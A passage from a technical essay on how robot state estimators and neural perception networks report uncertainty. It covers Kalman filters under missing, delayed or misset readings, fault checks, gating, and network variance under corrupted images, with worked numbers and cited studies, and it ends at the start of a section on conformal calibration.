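Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, worked out how many losses such a system tolerates. They treat a missing reading as one with infinite noise, which makes $K$ zero and leaves the prediction as it was. Each reading arrives with probability $\lambda$, independently of the others. A run of $n$ losses has probability $(1-\lambda)^n$ and multiplies the variance by $a^{2n}$, so long gaps get rarer but do more damage. Their contribution to the average stays finite only if $(1-\lambda)a^2 < 1$, or

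$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}.$$

The critical arrival probability is 0.36 for $a = 1.25$. The table applies the bounds of Sinopoli and colleagues to their example, with $q = 1$ and $r = 2.5$.

| Readings that arrive | Expected variance of the prediction, at least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 12 |
| 40% | 16 | 40 |
| 37% | 64 | 155 |
| 36% or fewer | grows without limit | |

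The threshold applies to the expected variance, which is an average over runs. In most runs the variance may be moderate most of the time, with an occasional long gap in measurements during which the robot falls over. For the pedestrian, $a = 1$, so the threshold is zero and any positive arrival rate keeps the expected variance finite.

The filter requires information about which readings arrived, but not the value of $\lambda$. A simpler filter with a constant $K$ does worse. If $K$ is set to the value that is best without losses, the formula of Sinopoli and colleagues gives a threshold of about 0.45 instead of 0.36.

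Real losses often come in bursts, for example when a van blocks the radio signal. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations: Tail Distribution and Critical Value* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2012) analyses losses whose probability depends on whether the channel is in a good or a bad state. In the scalar example, whether the expected variance stays bounded depends on the chance that one loss follows another. If that chance is 70%, the expected variance grows without limit even if 80% of all readings arrive, because $0.7 \times 1.56$ exceeds 1.

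Commands can also get lost on their way to the motors. Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues (2007) find in *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks* that the effect depends on whether the motors acknowledge the commands. If they do, the software knows what each motor did, and its choice of command doesn't affect the variance. The best command is then proportional to the estimate, as in ordinary certainty equivalence. Readings and commands each have a critical arrival probability, which is 17% for both in an example where errors grow by 10% per step.

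Without acknowledgements, uncertainty about whether a command took effect adds to the variance of the robot's state prediction. If commands arrive with probability $p$ and a command $u$ shifts the state by $bu$, each command adds $p(1-p)b^2u^2$. With $p = 0.8$ and $b = 1$, a command of 1 adds 0.16 and a command of 3 adds 1.44. Schenato and colleagues show that without acknowledgements, the best command is generally no longer proportional to the estimate, and the system tolerates fewer losses.

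### Noise that the filter doesn't know about

The formulas for $P$, $S$ and $K$ do not contain the reading $y$. If the sensor in the first example had read 500 instead of 53, the estimate would have jumped to 350, and the variance would still have been 0.667. The NASA handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025) points out that for a linear system one can calculate all the values of $K$ in advance and store them in a table.

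Now suppose that rain raises the true noise variance from 1 to 4 while the setting stays at $r = 1$. The filter keeps correcting by $K = 0.618$ of each prediction error, and its reported variance stays at 0.618. The real error variance $V$ satisfies

$$V = (1-K)^2(V+q) + K^2 r_{\text{true}},$$

a case of what Carpenter and D'Souza call Joseph's formula, which holds for any $K$. The solution is 1.96. A filter with the correct setting would have had a real and a reported variance of 1.56. The wrong setting therefore makes the estimate only moderately worse, but the reported variance is too small by a factor of three. A margin that should fail 5% of the time would now fail 18% of the time.

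The same thing can happen with the assumed movement. *Bias-Variance Trade-off in Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observers* (2024) distinguishes between the ideal variance, the variance the filter calculates, and the true variance. It proves that the true variance always exceeds the ideal if $q$ is wrong.

The next table applies several faults to the pedestrian example. Each has lasted for ten readings, or one second.

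| Fault | Reported variance | Real mean squared error | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| Readings flagged as missing | 10.6 | 10.6 | none |
| Noise variance 4 instead of 1 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 7.0 |
| Every reading 20 cm too high | 0.62 | 4.62 | 2.6 |
| Frozen reading | 0.62 | 11 | 0 |

The frozen sensor leaves the robot slightly worse informed than a sensor known to be dead would, but the reported variance is the same as for a healthy sensor.

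Errors in the motion model can cause similar problems even when the sensor works properly. In *Performance of the Kalman Filter and Smoother for Benchmark Studies*, Kurt and Orguner (2025) analyse filters that track a fixed path instead of the random movement they assume. They split the mean squared error into a part from sensor noise and a squared bias from the wrong motion model. For the pedestrian, the noise part is 0.45. If the pedestrian stands still, there is no other error, and the reported 0.618 is a little too high. If the pedestrian jogs away at 2 metres per second, the estimate lags by 12 centimetres and the total error rises to 1.97.

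### Checking the prediction errors

Some of these faults show up in the filter's prediction errors. The usual check divides each squared prediction error by its expected variance $S$. For a single measured quantity, the result should average 1 and exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. In the rain example it averages 2.66 and exceeds 3.84 for 23% of readings.

However, this check misses the constant bias. The first biased readings cause large prediction errors, but within about half a second the estimate has moved 20 centimetres too far out and agrees with the sensor again. The frozen reading makes prediction errors too small, so a check for only large errors misses it too.

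*Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) combines the check with an alarm for data that arrives too slowly. It also suspends new fault reports while the filter's variance is above a limit, because prediction errors then contain little information.

A state estimate can be inaccurate even when prediction errors are small. In *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026), a simulated drone tracker had an average score of 0.55 on this check, below the 3 expected for its three measured quantities, which suggests excessive caution. But the tracker was overconfident when its estimates were scored against the drone's true position and speed, which the simulation provided. Changing $r$ could not have fixed both problems, since it moves the two scores in the same direction. The cause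 was the filter's two-dimensional model, which couldn't represent some of the effects in the simulation.

Prediction errors can also give only a brief warning. In a satellite-tracking simulation in *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026), a disturbance caused an error on the scale of a kilometre. The prediction errors rose sharply, then returned to normal within about five hours. The reported variance was the same afterwards as before, so a later check of the filter would have shown no sign of the disturbance.

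A robot with two separate estimators can compare them without knowing its true state. If the estimates differ by more than their combined variances allow, at least one estimator is overconfident. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026) develops this comparison into a statistical test, but notes that the test doesn't identify which estimator is overconfident and that errors common to both cancel out. For example, two estimators that use the same badly calibrated camera can agree on the wrong position.

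### Re-estimating the noise

Adaptive filters use their own prediction errors to correct their settings. Researchers have worked on such filters since the 1970s, and *A geometric perspective of state estimation using Kalman filters* (2025) sorts the common methods into Bayesian, maximum likelihood, correlation and covariance matching approaches.

Covariance matching is the easiest method to follow. The prediction errors should have variance $P^- + r$, so the software can estimate $r$ by subtracting $P^-$ from their observed variance. In the rain example this gives $6.96 - 1.62 = 5.34$, which is too high because $P^-$ was too low. Rerunning the filter with the new setting and repeating the calculation gives 3.72, and a third round gives 4.07, close to the true value of 4.

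These figures assume an unlimited supply of readings. A variance estimated from 20 prediction errors is typically off by about 30%. Collecting those errors takes two seconds, and the robot in the first section had only two to three seconds before it reached the pedestrian.

Faster methods react to single readings. When the squared prediction error exceeds $S + r$, *Online Inertia Tensor Identification for Non-Cooperative Spacecraft via Augmented UKF* (2026) adds the excess to $r$. Suppose a reading is 50 centimetres from the prediction. The excess is $25 - 3.6 = 21.4$, so the filter treats the reading as very noisy, moves its estimate by only 7% of the difference, and reports a variance of 1.51 instead of 0.618. The reported variance now depends on the readings, but a single unlucky reading can raise it.

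It can also be hard to know which setting to change. Prediction errors with a variance of 6.96 can come from a sensor with noise variance 4, or from a pedestrian whose movements have variance 4.7 instead of 1. The filter should give new readings less weight in the first case and more in the second. The correlation between consecutive errors can distinguish the two cases. A filter that follows noisy readings too closely tends to overshoot, so its next error often has the opposite sign. The correlation would be zero with correct settings, but it is −0.19 in the first case and +0.24 in the second.

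Almuhaihi and Bernstein (2026), in *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics*, apply this principle to disturbances that are correlated over time, such as a pedestrian's tendency to keep moving in the same direction. Their filter adjusts its model of the disturbance to minimize the correlation between prediction errors. A filter can learn only a limited amount this way. *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026) cites a classic correlation method that works only if the number of unknown movement-noise terms is smaller than the number of state variables times the number of measured quantities.

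### Flags and timestamps

If the data is correctly labelled, the filter can handle missing and late readings without inferring anything from prediction errors. Suppose a reading arrives three steps late and nothing newer is available. With a correct timestamp, the filter can return to the time of the reading, correct the estimate there and predict forward, which gives a variance of $0.618 + 3 = 3.618$. If the software treats the same reading as current, it reports a variance of 0.82, while the actual error variance is 3.73.

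The flight software that Carpenter and D'Souza describe also projects its state back to the time of the measurement. They neglect the random disturbances during the delay because these are very small over a few seconds in orbit. Neglecting them would be a mistake with a pedestrian, whose random movement causes most of the error here.

A timestamp can be wrong, one of the problems that *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* addresses. If the pedestrian jogs at 2 metres per second, a timing error of 50 milliseconds shifts the reading by 10 centimetres, as much as the sensor's normal noise.

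### Rejecting surprising readings

Many filters discard readings that are too far from the prediction. *FusionCore* (2026), a program that combines readings from a robot's sensors, tests every measurement this way. It rejects a compass heading if the squared prediction error divided by $S$ exceeds 10.83, which should happen to one correct reading in a thousand. With the same threshold, the robot at the crossing would reject distance readings that differ from the prediction by more than 53 centimetres.

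This works well against isolated glitches. But the gate's width depends on the reported variance, so an overconfident filter can reject correct readings. Suppose the sensor freezes for three seconds, during which the pedestrian moves 1.2 metres. When the sensor recovers, its correct readings are 1.2 metres from the prediction, so the filter rejects them. Each rejection counts as a missing reading, so the variance grows and the gate widens. If the pedestrian stands still, the filter starts accepting readings again after 11 rejections, about a second later. If the pedestrian keeps walking away at 1 metre per second, the distance grows faster than the gate, and the filter rejects every reading from then on.

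If the software had flagged the frozen readings as missing, the gate would have been 1.9 metres wide by the time the sensor recovered, and the filter would have accepted the first good reading.

Gates can also fail without any sensor fault. In the tracking simulations of *Robust Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing Using Student's t Distribution* (2017), adding a gate to a Kalman filter often made its errors grow out of control, because sharp manoeuvres produced prediction errors as large as those from bad measurements. Filters that assume fatter-tailed noise did better. A filter can also limit the influence of surprising readings instead of discarding them. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) does this for some of its measurements by raising the assumed noise in proportion to how far the checked value exceeds its limit.

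If a filter starts rejecting good data, Carpenter and D'Souza suggest resetting the variance to a larger value while keeping the estimate, provided the estimate is still sound. They also recommend a command that lets operators force the filter to accept a type of measurement even if the gate would reject it.

A gate can also hide the overconfidence that causes the problem. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) warns against checking prediction errors only for readings that passed the gate, since the gate has already removed the largest errors. In the rain example, the squared prediction errors average 2.66 times their expected size. If an engineer excludes readings beyond the 95% limit, the average drops to 1.05 times and the noise setting looks almost correct.

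### Conditions for a trustworthy variance

Reported variance reflects missing data if the software tracks which readings are missing and how old the others are, and if the motion model roughly captures how fast things change between readings. For the variance to reflect changes in sensor noise, the filter also needs a noise setting that changes with conditions. For example, the sensor could report its signal quality, or the software could estimate the noise from recent prediction errors if it has time to collect enough of them.

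Sensor errors must also be independent from one reading to the next, since the filter treats each reading as new evidence. Carpenter and D'Souza warn that many modern sensors violate this condition because they smooth their data before sending it. A satellite navigation receiver with an internal filter may repeat much of the same error across several readings. The filter that receives these readings then averages them as if their errors were unrelated, and its variance becomes too small even if the receiver's stated accuracy is correct.

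A filter needs a separate variance for constant biases. NASA engineers sometimes call a filter "smug" if it ignores this uncertainty. One remedy, which Stanley Schmidt developed for the flight computers of the 1960s, includes the uncertainty of a bias in the calculations without estimating the bias itself. If the delivery robot's distance sensor typically has a bias of about 20 centimetres, adding that uncertainty with $K$ unchanged would raise the reported variance from 0.62 to 4.62, which is the real figure in the table of faults. The designer has to know that such biases occur and how large they tend to be, because the prediction errors don't reveal them. To find this out, the designer needs a second sensor with unrelated errors or a tape measure.

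## Measurements of learned models: whether variance rises with corrupted input

A Kalman filter calculates its variance from a motion model and a noise setting that an engineer specifies. Robots that work from camera images usually need neural networks, and an ordinary network outputs only a prediction, such as a distance of 6.0 metres to a pedestrian. Designers can also obtain a variance in several ways, but most of these methods don't measure image quality directly, so it takes experiments to find out whether the variance rises when the image gets worse.

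### How networks produce a variance

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both measure disagreement between predictions. The networks in an ensemble start from different random values, and training makes their predictions similar on images like those in the training data, but not necessarily on other images. Dropout runs one network several times, switching off random units each time. Loquercio and colleagues argue that this might reveal unusual inputs because a network represents common inputs redundantly, so losing a few units changes the prediction less than it would for rare inputs. The repeated runs slow their method, which processes about 10 images a second with 20 runs per image.

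A network can also have a second output for its error variance, $\sigma^2$. If $\mu$ is the prediction and $y$ the true value, training minimises

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2.$$

A larger $\sigma^2$ shrinks the penalty for an error but raises the second term. The average loss is smallest when $\sigma^2$ equals the mean squared error on inputs of that kind. The learned variance is therefore a forecast based on past errors, and training does not constrain it for kinds of input absent from the training data.

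Other methods estimate how far an input lies from the training data, for example by comparing the network's internal features for a new image with those for the training images. Evidential networks have a related aim. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that outputs an amount of evidence for each class. Its epistemic uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the number of classes plus the total evidence. With two classes, "road" and "not road", the uncertainty is 1 with no evidence and 0.1 with 18 units of evidence.

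Loquercio and colleagues propagate the sensor's stated noise through the network, and for a car camera they set that noise to two grey levels. If a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$ and each input has independent noise with variance 0.01, the result has a variance of $4 \times 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.05$. Many networks then replace negative results with zero. A result far below zero becomes zero with or without the noise, so none of its variance passes on. The final variance depends on the stated noise and on how sensitive the network is at that image. As with the setting $r$ in a Kalman filter, the real noise doesn't appear in the calculation.

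Under version $t$ of the network, the average of $y^2$ is $\sigma_t^2+\mu_t^2$. Averaging this over all versions and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the total variance as split in the first section, into the mean of the variances (aleatoric) plus the variance of the means (epistemic).

Suppose three networks estimate the distance to a pedestrian who is 6 metres away.

| Image | Predictions (m) | Standard deviation that each network outputs (m) | Mean variance | Variance of means | Total standard deviation (m) |
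|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.22 |
| Noise of a kind found in the training data | 5.7, 6.0, 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Unfamiliar noise | 5.0, 6.0, 7.0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.667 | 0.84 |
| Blank | 11.9, 12.0, 12.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.22 |

Both kinds of noise raise the total variance equally, but through different terms. The blank image raises neither term in this example, because all three networks predict the typical distance in their training data. The prediction is 6 metres off, but its standard deviation is the same as for the clean image.

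### Noise, blank images, repeated frames and masked channels

The table gives the response one would expect from each method.

| | Added noise | Blank image | Repeated frame | Masked channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Rises if the noise is unfamiliar | Should rise, unless the networks share a default answer | No change | Rises if masking is unfamiliar |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Rises if the noise is unfamiliar | Can stay low, since few units are active | No change | Rises if masking is unfamiliar |
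| Learned variance | Rises if training included such noise | Unpredictable unless training included blanks | No change | Rises if training included masking |
| Distance from training data | Rises if the internal features register the noise | Large | No change | Large if masking is unfamiliar |
| Propagated sensor noise | Little change while the stated noise is constant | Little change | No change | Rises only if the software states a large noise for that channel |

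No method that processes images one at a time can detect a repeated frame, because nothing is wrong with the image itself. Its variance is the same as the first time, apart from the randomness of dropout. A network that takes in several frames at once could in principle respond to the repetition, but identical frames look much like a scene in which nothing moves. Ordinary software can detect the fault by comparing frames directly, because two frames from a working camera almost never match in every pixel.

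Dropout can underestimate uncertainty on blank images. When every pixel is zero, only the network's biases keep any units active, and switching off a unit that already outputs zero changes nothing, so repeated runs can agree closely.

Classifiers can also stay confident because they have to divide 100% of the probability among the classes they were built for. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then gave them images of letters. Most methods classified the letters as digits with high confidence.

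A plan based on blank images can also look reasonable. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) tested a driving planner on recorded scenes with all its camera images blanked. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path rose from 0.59 to 2.76 metres, and the collision rate of the planned paths rose from 0.09% to 1.83%. Most of the paths were still collision-free, so a controller that receives only the path might be unable to detect that the cameras had failed.

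### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these methods on increasingly degraded inputs. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five intensities to two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their main measure was expected calibration error, which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of predictions with similar confidence. A network that is 90% confident but right 70% of the time has an error of 20 percentage points.

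The table gives this error in percentage points across all the distorted versions of each collection. The worst quarter of the versions have errors above the upper quartile.

| | Ordinary network | Rescaled confidence | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
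| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 10.9 | 5.3 |

Calibration got worse with stronger distortion for every method. Ensembles did best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. The "rescaled" column shows a correction that the researchers fitted on clean images, which worked well on clean and slightly distorted images but helped much less when the distortion was strong. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help with medium or strong distortion.

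Uncertainty may still have risen in these results. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% while confidence falls from 90% to 70%, the network has become both less confident and worse calibrated. A robot that slows down when confidence is below 75% would respond correctly, but one that uses the confidence to calculate a collision probability would underestimate the risk.

### Three claims about a rising variance

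"Variance rises with corruption" can mean that variance is higher on average for corrupted input, that it rises steadily with severity, or that it rises in proportion to the error. Suppose rain gets heavier in three steps, and three models output the following standard deviations, in metres, for the distance to a pedestrian.

| Rain | Standard deviation of the actual errors | Model A | Model B | Model C |
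|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Light | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Heavy | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.6 |

All three models predict a larger standard deviation in rain than in dry weather. If the robot switches to a fallback policy when the standard deviation exceeds 0.4 metres, Model A triggers the switch in light and heavy rain but not in medium rain. With Model B, a threshold such as 0.28 metres separates medium and heavy rain from the other conditions. However, only Model C's standard deviations can be used to set a safety margin. Model B's are too small for this, because in heavy rain 1.645 standard deviations come to 0.58 metres, and an error in the dangerous direction would exceed that 36% of the time instead of 5%.

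### Higher on average

Adding glare to an image can leave a model about as confident as it was without the glare. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five models that answer questions about driving scenes, such as how many cars are visible. They added glare, fog, motion blur or lens occlusion to the images. On a set of 1,117 questions about street scenes in Boston and Singapore, glare, a bright spot several hundred pixels across, reduced performance the most.

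| Model | Accuracy, clean → glare (%) | Calibration error, clean → glare | Implied average confidence, clean → glare (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 92 → 93 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 93 → 93 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 74 → 78 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 69 → 67 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 59 → 58 |

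The last column is inferred from the other two, assuming that each model is overconfident at every level of confidence. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. Qwen's accuracy dropped by 13 percentage points and Gemma's by 8, but on that assumption their average confidence hardly changed. Even Alpamayo, which Nvidia built for driving, became only slightly less confident.

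Mammen and colleagues also computed an uncertainty score that accounts for how much the image contributed to the answer. They measured how often a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one, where 50% is chance. For LLaVA-OneVision, glare lowered this from 65% to 52%, so a controller could hardly have used the score to tell right answers from wrong ones under glare. The strength of each corruption varied at random from image to image, so the study can't show how confidence changes as corruption gets more severe.

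A network can learn a much stronger response from training on faults. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, simulated 13 camera and lidar faults in the driving simulator CARLA. They recorded the damage to each pixel of every damaged image on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushed the variance at a pixel with damage $M$ towards $e^{3M}$ times its clean value, so a destroyed pixel would get about 20 times the normal variance. For the lidar's object detector, the factor was 100.

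Tao and colleagues had good reason to add this supervision, because the usual training loss ties variance to the size of the error, and a badly damaged image may contain too little information to learn from. They also warn that mixing clean and damaged images in training can distort the averages a network stores for scaling its signals, which can push the variance output to its minimum.

The table gives results for the most severe third of cases of each fault. Severity is the average damage across the image.

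| Fault | Severity | Variance relative to clean input |
|---|---|---|
| Camera signal lost | 100% | 37.5× |
| Motion blur | 91% | 29.1× |
| Low light | 60% | 7.1× |
| Dirt on the lens | 59% | 11.8× |
| Patches of image noise | 45% | 5.8× |
| Colour shift | 11% | 1.1× |
| Lidar signal lost | 100% | 57.9× |
| Part of the lidar's view blocked | 64% | 37.7× |
| Lidar measurement noise | 54% | 5.7× |

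For 12 of the 13 faults, the variance was at least three times its value on clean input. It rose less for the colour shift, which Tao and colleagues attribute to a feature extractor that barely responds to colour. The training target may also have contributed, since the formula gives a factor of only 1.4 for damage of 11%.

These numbers are strong evidence that networks can learn to recognise faults their designers anticipated. Tao and colleagues tested on new routes and sometimes at severities beyond the training range, but the network had trained on all nine faults in the table. They also concede that its variance is no longer informative when the signal is lost completely, and suggest adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback policy.

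### Rising with severity

Variance can rise steadily as simple noise increases. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) adds a second network that estimates a trained network's errors from its input and prediction. The test added noise at seven levels, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.5, to inputs scaled from 0 to 1, and the average uncertainty rose with the noise. To check whether this happened only because noisy inputs changed the first network's predictions, the experimenters paired noisy inputs with the predictions for clean ones, and the trend largely persisted.

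Missing stretches of data can have a similar effect. *EviDep* (2026), which estimates depression severity from recorded interviews, degraded up to 90% of each data sequence. Both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty generally rose with the error.

Results for camera faults are more mixed. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies 12 kinds of corruption at five severities to ten short driving videos, producing 600 corrupted clips. Aher then tested a network that scores camera health from 0 to 1. This score is not a model variance, but both have to detect a bad image without the clean one for comparison. The correct score is defined to fall as severity increases.

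| Corruption | Correlation between predicted and correct health |
|---|---|
| Underexposure | 0.77 |
| Motion blur | 0.73 |
| Rain | 0.64 |
| Snow | 0.29 |
| Defocus blur | 0.12 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 |
| Sensor noise | −0.16 |

Predicted health fell with each increase in severity for only six of the 12 corruptions. In low light, it averaged 0.43 at the mildest level, 0.46 at the middle level and 0.17 at the most severe. Clean clips averaged 0.38, so a robot using this score would have trusted moderately dark images more than clean ones. Corrupted clips averaged 0.28 overall, so comparing only the clean and corrupted averages would hide the cases where the score did not fall as corruption worsened.

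A steady rise in a sensor's variance also doesn't guarantee a sensible overall response. Tao and colleagues use variance to set each sensor's weight. As lidar damage rose from zero to 90%, the lidar's weight fell steadily from 0.25 to 0.01. But when they damaged both sensors together, the camera's weight kept growing as its images got worse, because the lidar's variance has a wider range and the camera seemed more reliable by comparison.

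Distance can serve as a proxy for severity, since objects should be easier to detect up close. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) simulated a car driving through rain at night towards a scene partly hidden by a parked ambulance. The detectors' confidence rose and then dropped as the car got closer. A car that braked whenever confidence was low might brake, release the brakes and then brake again.

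A controller needs variance to track prediction error, however, and error doesn't always rise steadily with the severity of corruption. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) describes a medical system that combines chest X-rays, heart traces and laboratory values. The system's learned reliability score didn't track the severity of unfamiliar corruption, but stronger distortion of the laboratory values didn't steadily worsen the predictions either. If an image has twice as much noise and the predictions are just as accurate, the variance should stay the same.

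### In proportion to error

Loquercio and colleagues tested whether the predicted variance still matches the errors when the noise changes. Their networks predicted steering angles from car camera images with added noise of variance 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. They kept the noise variance given to their own method at 0.01 throughout. They scored each method by its log-likelihood, which is high if the predictions are accurate and the predicted variance matches the errors.

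| Method | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Propagated noise without dropout | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Learned variance with dropout | 0.99 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Propagated noise with dropout (their method) | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The learned variance has the best score at the lowest noise level and the worst at the highest, as one would expect of a forecast based on past errors. Loquercio and colleagues conclude that their method copes better with increasing noise than the alternatives. Their method has the best score at a noise level of 0.1, but two of the other three beat it at 0.05, and the scores of those two also worsen less from the lowest level to the highest.

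One can't tell from the scores whether the variances were too small, because even a perfectly calibrated model scores lower when its errors grow. If the errors are normally distributed, doubling them lowers a calibrated model's score by 0.69. Its score would drop by 0.84, as their method's did, if its errors grew by a factor of 2.3. To separate the effect of larger errors from that of variances that are too small, one would need the errors and the variances at each noise level.

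A correlation between variance and error can be just as ambiguous. *Uncertainty-Aware Mapping from 3D Keypoints to Anatomical Landmarks for Markerless Biomechanics* (2026) estimates the positions of anatomical landmarks from points tracked on a moving body. Errors rose steadily as the noise added to those points increased to 30 millimetres, but the rank correlation between uncertainty and error stayed between 0.592 and 0.597. The model could therefore still rank frames by reliability at each noise level. However, the correlation would also stay the same if every error tripled and no variance changed. A fixed variance threshold would then accept the same frames with three times the error.

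The training formula can itself make a network overconfident. Yu and colleagues show that the usual formula for evidential networks keeps rewarding more evidence for the predicted class even when the amount of evidence is already right, so the network outputs too little uncertainty.

Calibration can be poor even without added corruption. *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels* (2026) examined MonoProb, a model that estimates distances from a single camera. Its errors were 1.94 times as large as the uncertainty it predicted. If the errors were normally distributed, a safety margin meant to fail 5% of the time would fail about 20% of the time. The ratio was larger where the predicted uncertainty was small, and largest at the nearest distances, where overconfidence is most dangerous for a robot. Multiplying every predicted uncertainty by 1.94 would therefore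 still leave the model overconfident at close range, which is a problem for the calibration methods in the next section.

Uncertainty estimates for depth models can also miss individual errors, and the best method varies between datasets. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025) compares five methods, one of which runs the network on altered copies of an image and measures the spread of the results. In one indoor scene, this method gave high uncertainty to the background but missed a large error on a chair's backrest. In *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), the learned variance alone gave poor uncertainty estimates for networks trained on KITTI, a set of driving recordings, but including the variance helped for networks trained on NYU, a set of indoor images.

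Predicted uncertainty can still rise in proportion to actual error. *MAC-I$^2$* (2026) estimates a drone's motion from its camera and calculates the uncertainty of that motion from a learned uncertainty for each tracked point. Its evaluation grouped the estimates for EuRoC, a standard set of drone recordings, by predicted uncertainty and compared each group's predicted uncertainty with its average error. The two were nearly equal across the range. Motion estimation makes this easier because known geometry connects the tracked points to the final estimate, so the network only has to estimate how accurate each point is. The comparison covers a single set of recordings and doesn't show how well the match would hold under faults absent from the training data.

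### From the camera image to the controls

A perception network's variance can protect a robot only if the controller uses it. Loquercio and colleagues tested a simple way to do this on a simulated drone. A network corrected the drone's physical model for effects such as air resistance, and the controller ignored the correction whenever its variance exceeded five times the usual level. This reduced tracking error by 8% on a figure-eight course and by 2% on a circle, compared with always applying the correction.

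Arnez, Radermacher and Espinoza (2022), in *Quantifying and Using System Uncertainty in UAV Navigation*, passed uncertainty from a perception network to the control networks of a simulated drone that flies through gates. The perception network compresses each camera image into ten numbers, which the control networks turn into four commands: forward, sideways and vertical speed, and turning rate. For each image, the researchers ran the perception network 32 times with dropout and gave each result to five control networks, producing 160 predictions.

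They then gave the system an unfamiliar image of two gates. The predictions for sideways speed and turning rate formed two peaks, so the ambiguity in the image did affect the control predictions. A mean and a variance would have hidden the two peaks. If half of the predictions are 1 m/s to the left and half are 1 m/s to the right, the mean is zero and the drone flies straight ahead, between the gates. The variance is large, but a single broad peak around zero could have the same variance, and in that case flying straight ahead might be right.

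In flight tests, Arnez and colleagues randomly shifted the gates of a circular track and counted how many the drone passed, out of a maximum of 32. According to Arnez (2025), in *Quantifying and Using Uncertainty in Deep Learning-based UAV Navigation*, small shifts moved a gate by up to 1 metre inward or outward and up to 2 metres in height, while large shifts moved it by up to 1.5 and 3 metres respectively.

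| System | Gates passed, small shifts | Gates passed, large shifts |
|---|---|---|
| One control network, one sample from perception | 15.2 | 4.4 |
| Five control networks, 32 samples, no dropout in perception | 17.7 | 6.0 |
| The same with dropout in perception | 19.8 | 9.2 |
| The same with dropout and a different rule for choosing the command | 28.9 | 23.1 |

The systems in the first three rows use the average prediction. Adding dropout to perception gained them two or three gates. Changing the decision rule gained 9 to 14 more with the same networks and uncertainty. The new rule picks the control network whose predictions depend least on which of the 32 perception results it receives, then follows a peak of its predictions instead of the average.

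It isn't clear how much of that gain comes from the uncertainty. The new rule selects the lowest predicted forward speed, and a slower drone has more time to line up with each gate. Arnez and colleagues didn't test a drone that flew equally slowly without using its uncertainty. The experiment also didn't test sensor noise, because shifting the gates changes the scene but not the quality of the images.

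## Calibration methods: turning variance into a safety margin

A margin of 1.645 standard deviations fails 5% of the time only if the errors are normally distributed and the standard deviation is correct. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that even unlimited training data would not necessarily make a network's standard deviation reliable, because the usual training loss assumes normally distributed errors and real ones usually aren't. Disagreement within an ensemble is even harder to interpret. If three networks differ by 10 centimetres, their typical error could be 5 centimetres or a metre. Finding out requires comparing their predictions with true values on data not used in training.

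Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, turns this comparison into a margin that contains the true value in a guaranteed share of cases, called the coverage.

### A margin from 99 past errors

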